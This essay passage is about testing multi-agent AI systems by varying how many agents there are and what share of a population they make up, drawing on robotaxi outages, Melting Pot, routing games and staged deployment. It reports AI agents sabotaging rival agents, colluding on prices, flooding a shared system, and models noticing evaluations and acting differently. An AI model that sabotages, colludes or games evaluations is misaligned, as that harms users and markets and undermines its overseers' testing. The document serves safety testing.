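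Police suspected a system failure. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was. Several cars behind them could not brake in time and hit them. The explanation is plausible, but Baidu had still not published the cause in September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

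If the shared service itself failed, more remote staff would not have helped. Testers could have cut one car's connection on a closed track to find out how the car responds, but that test would not have shown how many other cars would lose their connections at the same moment. Stopping in the lane may be a tolerable response for one car on a quiet street, but it is a poor one when 100 cars do it on a city's main roads.

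A few weeks later, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). A draft national standard completed in June requires a car to use its own systems to handle a failed connection or a failure of remote help. In August, Apollo Go cars resumed carrying passengers in some outer districts of Wuhan.

### Honking in a car park

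In a minor episode in 2024, Waymo cars responded to one another, which they did not have to do in the blackout. Dozens of them honked at one another at night in a San Francisco car park and woke the neighbours. The software made a car sound its horn when another car came too close, according to Engadget's *Waymo driverless cars have gotten inexplicably chatty*. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* adds that the other car had to be reversing towards it, and describes the result as chain reactions.

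This rule is sensible on a street, where a car seldom reverses towards a waiting robotaxi and a honk may prevent a collision. In the car park, nearly every car nearby was another Waymo manoeuvring in a tight space, so the rule applied repeatedly. The share of nearby cars that were copies mattered here, unlike in the queue for remote help.

"Chain reaction" may be too strong a term, though. Under the rule as described, each honk requires a car to move too close, so one honk does not trigger another. Many cars moving in a crowded car park would be enough to explain the noise. Waymo addressed the honking with a software update.

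## Tests that vary the number and share of agents

Waymo's honking rule caused no trouble on streets, where few of the nearby cars were Waymos. Testers could have found the problem by parking a few dozen of the cars together for one night. Tests of this kind change the number of agents, their share of the population or both:

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
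| Several shares and group sizes | Differences between the mixes tried | A threshold between or beyond them | Many repeated runs |
| Random shares across separate groups | Effects on the agents and on everyone else | Effects that cross from group to group | Many separate towns, markets or groups |
| One agent's response rule, then a calculation | Slow growth, and thresholds in very large populations | Situations that nobody measured | Measuring every situation that matters |
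| One shock to many copies | Copies that fail or switch together | Shocks that nobody thought of | Low for software, high on real streets |
| Deployment in stages | Problems that nobody foresaw | Rare events that do not occur during a stage | Time, and some real harm |

### Majority, minority and copies only

Melting Pot, a set of test scenarios from DeepMind, puts the tested agents in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others. The agents learn by trial and error in small worlds like simple video games, where players harvest apples that regrow slowly, clean a shared river or cook together. Developers may train their agents in a world for as long as they like, but the agents do not meet the other players until the test (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021). DeepMind trained these background players to have particular habits,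 such as cleaning the river only if others do.

The tested agents are a minority among background players in a visitor scenario and a majority in a resident scenario. In a universalization scenario, every player is a copy of the same agent.

The raw score is the average reward of the tested agents. If m of the players are tested agents and R_i is the total reward of player i, then

raw score = (1/m) × (sum of R_i over the m tested agents)

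The team rescales this so that the worst agent in each scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst is often an agent that acts at random, and the best is often one trained on that scenario. If these two earn 10 and 50 apples, an agent that earns 30 scores 0.5.

This scale suits comparisons between agents, but it makes it hard to compare results across shares. An agent might score 0.8 in the minority and 0.6 in the majority even though it earned more apples in the majority, because each scenario is scaled to its own best and worst results. Scenarios can also differ in their background players. To isolate the effect of the share, a tester should compare raw rewards and keep the background players the same.

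The score also doesn't measure how the background players fare, so an agent can do well at their expense. The team proposes the background players' rewards as a second measure, since these rewards may indicate how the agents would affect people. The team's reported results for this measure exclude the resident scenarios because they had too few background players.

The 2021 version had 21 worlds and about 85 scenarios. In one world, players carry molecules around to keep two cycles of chemical reactions running. Agents trained with a method called OPRE did well in training and in most scenarios, but poorly when all players were copies of one agent. Some of the agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining work. A test among varied partners would not have revealed this weakness.

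Testing an agent only with copies of itself can also miss failures. In two coordination games, agents rewarded for the whole group's success did about as well in training as agents rewarded for their own. Among unfamiliar players, the group-rewarded agents' scores fell closer to those of an agent acting at random, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) applied the majority and minority design to language models. In its contest, 25 teams built agents around the same small model, and the agents haggled over prices, decided whether to strike and negotiated alliances between villages. The average score was 0.426,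 where 0 and 1 are each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum. That average combines majority and minority scenarios, so it does not show which role the agents did worse in.

### Raising the share in steps

Melting Pot samples a few mixes. A finer test raises the agent share in steps and keeps everything else the same, as Ezaki and colleagues did in their two-road game. Each group had 20 players, who received a routing tip and a warning that others might follow it. The table gives average travel times in minutes:

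| Agents among 20 players | Agents | Humans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 80.2 | 43.5 | 71.0 |
| 20 | 96 | – | 96 |

The average for everyone hardly changes up to a share of 50%. A tester who stopped there would have predicted about 62 minutes for a population of agents, a third less than the true figure. Averaging agents and humans separately reveals a problem earlier. With ten agents, the agents' trips already take nine minutes longer than the humans' trips, and the humans' trips are shorter than in the all-human group. The team ran the all-human and all-agent groups at other times and with different incentives, which could explain differences of a minute or so, but not the far larger jump when everyone is an agent.

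Testing only the two ends of the range is not safe either. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, the average similarity of the participants' final descriptions was 0.695 without agents and 0.725 with 75% agents, but it fell to 0.534 when a third of the participants were agents. A tester who compared only 0% and 75% would have concluded that agents make little difference. The evidence for the exact shape of this curve is weak, because the condition with 12.5% agents had only 24 participants, three of them agents, and ordinary differences between groups could account for some of the pattern.

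Tests need to vary group size separately from the share of agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studied how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention that a population of language models has already settled on. The share required changed with the size of the population, the model and the two competing conventions. A 10% minority that fails to overturn a convention among 20 agents might therefore succeed among 2,000.

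The number of runs grows quickly because each share is tested at each group size. Five shares and four group sizes, with 30 repeats of each mix, take 600 runs. Even then, if something goes wrong in one run in 20, there is about a 21% chance that it won't happen in any of the 30 repeats of a given mix.

### Random shares across separate groups

When agents are already in use, towns with many of them may differ in other ways from towns with few, so a tester can't isolate the agents' effect just by comparing the towns. Economists avoid this problem by setting each town's share at random.

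In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young, educated jobseekers in France who got job-search help. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, with 47 markets per share, then randomly chose which eligible jobseekers in each market would get the help. After eight months, jobseekers assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gain did not last, and it came partly from making jobseekers without help less likely to find work, particularly where jobs were scarce. The net benefit was very small.

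The markets with a share of 0% show this. Suppose 40 of 100 jobseekers would find work without the programme, and the programme helps 50 of them to take five jobs that the other 50 would have got. Then 25 of the helped jobseekers find work and 15 of the others do, so within this market the programme seems to raise the chance of a job from 30% to 50%. But the total is still 40 of 100, the same as in a market without the programme, so the programme has created no jobs.

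The same design would suit pricing software. A supplier could offer its program to none, one or both of the petrol stations in each small town. But if the German results are right, drivers would pay more in towns where both stations used the program, so someone would have to decide in advance what price increase would end the experiment.

The number of groups limits what such an experiment can show, however many people take part. Ezaki and colleagues had 240 people and 240 agents, but these formed only 24 mixed groups, in eight blocks of three. The imbalance between the roads rose with the agent share in every block. If the blocks were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be one in 256. But some blocks shared a recruitment period, and when the team treated those as single units, the probability was one in 16 or one in four, depending on how the team combined them.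 The agent share also varied with the order of recruitment, so the assignment was not fully random.

The groups must not affect one another either. Using cities as the groups in a robotaxi test may break this rule, because Waymo's remote staff serve cars across the country. If Waymo doubled its fleet in one city, cars in a city with an unchanged fleet might also wait longer for help, and comparing the two cities would underestimate the harm.

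### A calculation from one agent's responses

A tester who knows how one agent responds can compute what a population of copies would do, as with the gain of a car or the table of responses in the naming game. The two-road game allows a similar calculation. Let f be the share of players who take the road that was less crowded the day before. If f stays about the same from day to day, Ezaki and colleagues' formula for the average travel time in minutes becomes

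60 + 160 × (f − 1/2)²

In the mixed groups, the agents took that road at most 2% of the time on average, whatever their share. With f between 0 and 0.02, the formula gives 97 to 100 minutes for a population made up entirely of agents, close to the 96 minutes the team measured. So a tester could have predicted the trouble in an all-agent population from the groups with only five agents, even though travel times there looked normal, by checking which road the agents chose.

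The calculation works because the agents behaved in much the same way in every mix. The humans, however, took the less crowded road more often as agents were added, going from 51% of the time among themselves to 65%, 83% and 91% with 5, 10 and 15 agents present. A calculation that kept the human responses fixed therefore overestimated the imbalance. In this game at least, an all-agent population was easier to predict than a mixed one.

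A response rule can also go out of date. When the team switched on reasoning in the same model, average travel time in the all-agent groups with the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. Agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default setting even without the warning. A developer would have to measure the responses again after every change of model or reasoning setting.

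### The same shock for many copies

The power cut in San Francisco caused trouble because many cars faced the same problem at once. A tester can recreate this condition by giving many copies of an agent the same unusual event and counting how many react the same way.

Ezaki and colleagues changed the daily message sent to 50 agents halfway through a run. In five runs, they replaced figures on yesterday's travel times with the tip and the warning. The next day, no agent took the less crowded road, and average travel time later rose from 72 minutes to more than 90. In five other runs, they made the opposite change. Almost every agent then switched to the nearly empty road and jammed it, before traffic gradually improved. The harm came from agents switching together, as with the 200 navigation agents in the earlier example.

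A shared starting point can have the same effect. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents began building a game together at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity for running jobs, and they flooded it with programs that checked for a free place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

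Testing many kinds of disruption is more useful than testing many copies of an agent. Suppose one kind of disruption in ten stops an agent, and all copies respond alike. A test with 1,000 copies and one disruption finds the problem 10% of the time, while a test with ten copies and 20 different disruptions finds it 88% of the time. Ten copies are enough to show that they stop together. The tester can then calculate how 1,000 stopped agents would affect a shared queue or road.

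In their 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues recommend testing systems made of several agents by making tools unavailable, delaying responses or corrupting the messages between agents. Testers then check whether the system stops the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers from it.

### Deployment in stages

No simulation includes everything, so the last test is gradual use in the real world. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. Agents first run in simplified simulations, then in a realistic but isolated environment, then in a limited pilot with extra supervision, and finally in full deployment with monitoring. A discrepancy between stages is a reason to investigate before going on.

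The 2025 report proposes a safety factor for going from simulation to reality. If agents fail in 0.1% of simulated runs and the tester applies a factor of ten, the tester plans for a failure rate of 1%. This helps when the simulation produces the right kind of failure but at the wrong frequency. But if a failure begins only above 300 agents and the simulation had 50, the observed rate is zero, and multiplying it by a safety factor doesn't change it.

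Growing in small steps limits the damage from such a threshold even when nobody knows where it is. In the earlier blackout example, a company that doubled its fleet from 200 to 400 robotaxis would face ten-minute waits. If it grew by 10% at a time, its first fleet above the staff's limit of 300 would have about 322 cars, and the wait would be about two minutes. However, the company would learn this only if a blackout happened at that stage. It could run even 400 cars through a year of good weather without noticing the problem, so it makes sense to simulate a shock at each stage.

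Extra supervision can also distort a pilot. Reid and colleagues noted in 2025 that people may work more closely with the agents during a pilot than they will afterwards, which can hide poor coordination among the agents. A company could reduce supervision before adding agents, to see the effect of each change separately.

Limits also need someone who can enforce them across companies, because four companies that each keep their agents to a quarter of a market can together fill it with agents running the same model. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report therefore assigns part of the task to whoever runs an environment that several organisations share. The operator would monitor the whole population and use circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that slow or pause activity when, for instance, a shared resource runs low. The report advises keeping the trigger conditions secret so that agents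 cannot learn to stay just below them.

### Unknown partners and simulated people

Developers do not know which agents theirs will meet in two years. Melting Pot and the Concordia contest therefore keep some partners hidden until the final test. This precaution seems justified. According to Smith and colleagues, several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the final test, possibly because the teams had tuned them too closely to familiar partners.

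Hidden partners reflect the organisers' guesses about which agents a system will meet in the future. But a developer already has one likely future partner to test with, a copy of its own agent. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation without access to the real partners test against a range of plausible ones, including other copies of its agent. They prefer joint tests, in which each organisation brings its own agents, because results from substitute partners depend on the tester's assumptions about the real ones.

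Simulated humans are a weaker substitute. In Ezaki and colleagues' game, all-human groups of 20 averaged about 62 minutes whether the message gave figures or a warning. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with the figures and 96 with the warning. Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, whereas the agents were nearly all alike. Nobody had asked the agents to imitate people, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap, but a tester who had used them as stand-ins would have found jams that real people avoid.

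Real people may also know less than simulated ones about the share of AI agents. At the end of the mixed games, participants guessed that 63%, 67% and 69% of the players were AI agents, when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%. They adapted to the agents' behaviour without a good idea of how many there were. A simulated human whose prompt contains the true share would have information that the participants lacked.

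A test with 100% AI agents needs no simulated humans. It also rules out the possibility that a threshold lies just above the highest share tested, since no share exceeds 100%. For software agents, such a test is often easier to set up than a mixed one, because a developer can start as many copies as it can pay for. Real humans are then necessary only for tests at intermediate shares, where their reactions matter most. A threshold in the number of agents can still lie beyond the largest run, so testers need to estimate it by calculation or increase the number gradually in deployment.

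### Cost and test awareness

Large runs are expensive. Anthropic had 45 agents work together to search 15 software projects for security flaws, which used 27 million tokens, and it ran groups of up to 80 agents for 12 hours at a time. Reid and colleagues note that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that runs must be repeated because chance affects the results. A cheaper model would save money, but its response rule may be different, in which case the results may not apply to the real agents. It is probably better to run small groups of the real agents and spend the rest of the budget on measuring how a single agent responds.

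Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing, and counts awareness of being evaluated as one form of it. The problem is worse when the agents are copies of one model, because if one detects that a simulated market is a test, the others probably will too, and adding more copies does not average out the error.

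Reid and colleagues recommend giving an agent the same task while varying what its instructions say about its situation, for example that this is a test, that it is real use, or that nobody is monitoring. If the behaviour changes, the tester should not trust the result. Unchanged behaviour is only moderately reassuring, because the agent may ignore the statement and judge by other clues. Testers can also compare the results with records of how the agents responded to similar situations in limited real use.

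### What guidance asks for and what developers test

Official guidance now covers interaction between agents. In a companion report on AI agents, Casper and Mindermann tell deployers to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even if each agent has passed a safety evaluation. They tell developers to consider how errors spread and accumulate, how failures may coincide when agents share components, and where feedback loops could form. They also say developers and deployers should test across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. The practical guidance does not specify which agent shares or group sizes to test, or what result would count as a failure.

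The companion report also cites other official documents, including a Chinese standardisation study that lists deadlock and overloaded resources among the dangers of multi-agent systems, and a Singaporean framework that mentions unpredictable outcomes and cascading effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries back, also finds that interactions between agents introduce further risks, according to Reid and colleagues. The 2025 Australian report suggests increasing the number of simulated agents to look for tipping points, and the 2026 Australian report recommends starting with few agents and adding more as trust in the safeguards grows.

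Anthropic has published experiments that vary the number of agents. In its game-building project, each group had 10 to 80 agents, all running the same model. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes merged into the common version fell steeply as groups grew. The share stayed high with newer models, but for most of them this was because the agents rarely worked on the same files. In a pricing game with three to eight sellers, agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any channel still matched one another's prices to the penny.

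Another of the company's experiments used only three agents. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Agents of every model tested still began to sabotage their rivals. The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or did not end. All three agents in a run used the same model, so the result does not show whether a Mythos 5 agent would reach a truce with a more aggressive agent or lose to it.

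Microsoft and Google DeepMind have also worked on large groups of agents. According to Casper and Mindermann, Microsoft found in its tests risks that arise only in a network, such as harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent and false information that grows as it is passed on. Google DeepMind's framework covers congestion, cascades and agents that synchronise without communicating. Casper and Mindermann's summary includes no comparison of different shares of agents in either case.

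The share of agents varies in Melting Pot, in the Concordia contest, and in the road and description games with human participants. Anthropic's experiments vary only the number of agents, but its pricing game would be easy to extend. With eight sellers, the company could replace one copy at a time with a person or another developer's model and get results for nine shares, from 0 to 100%.
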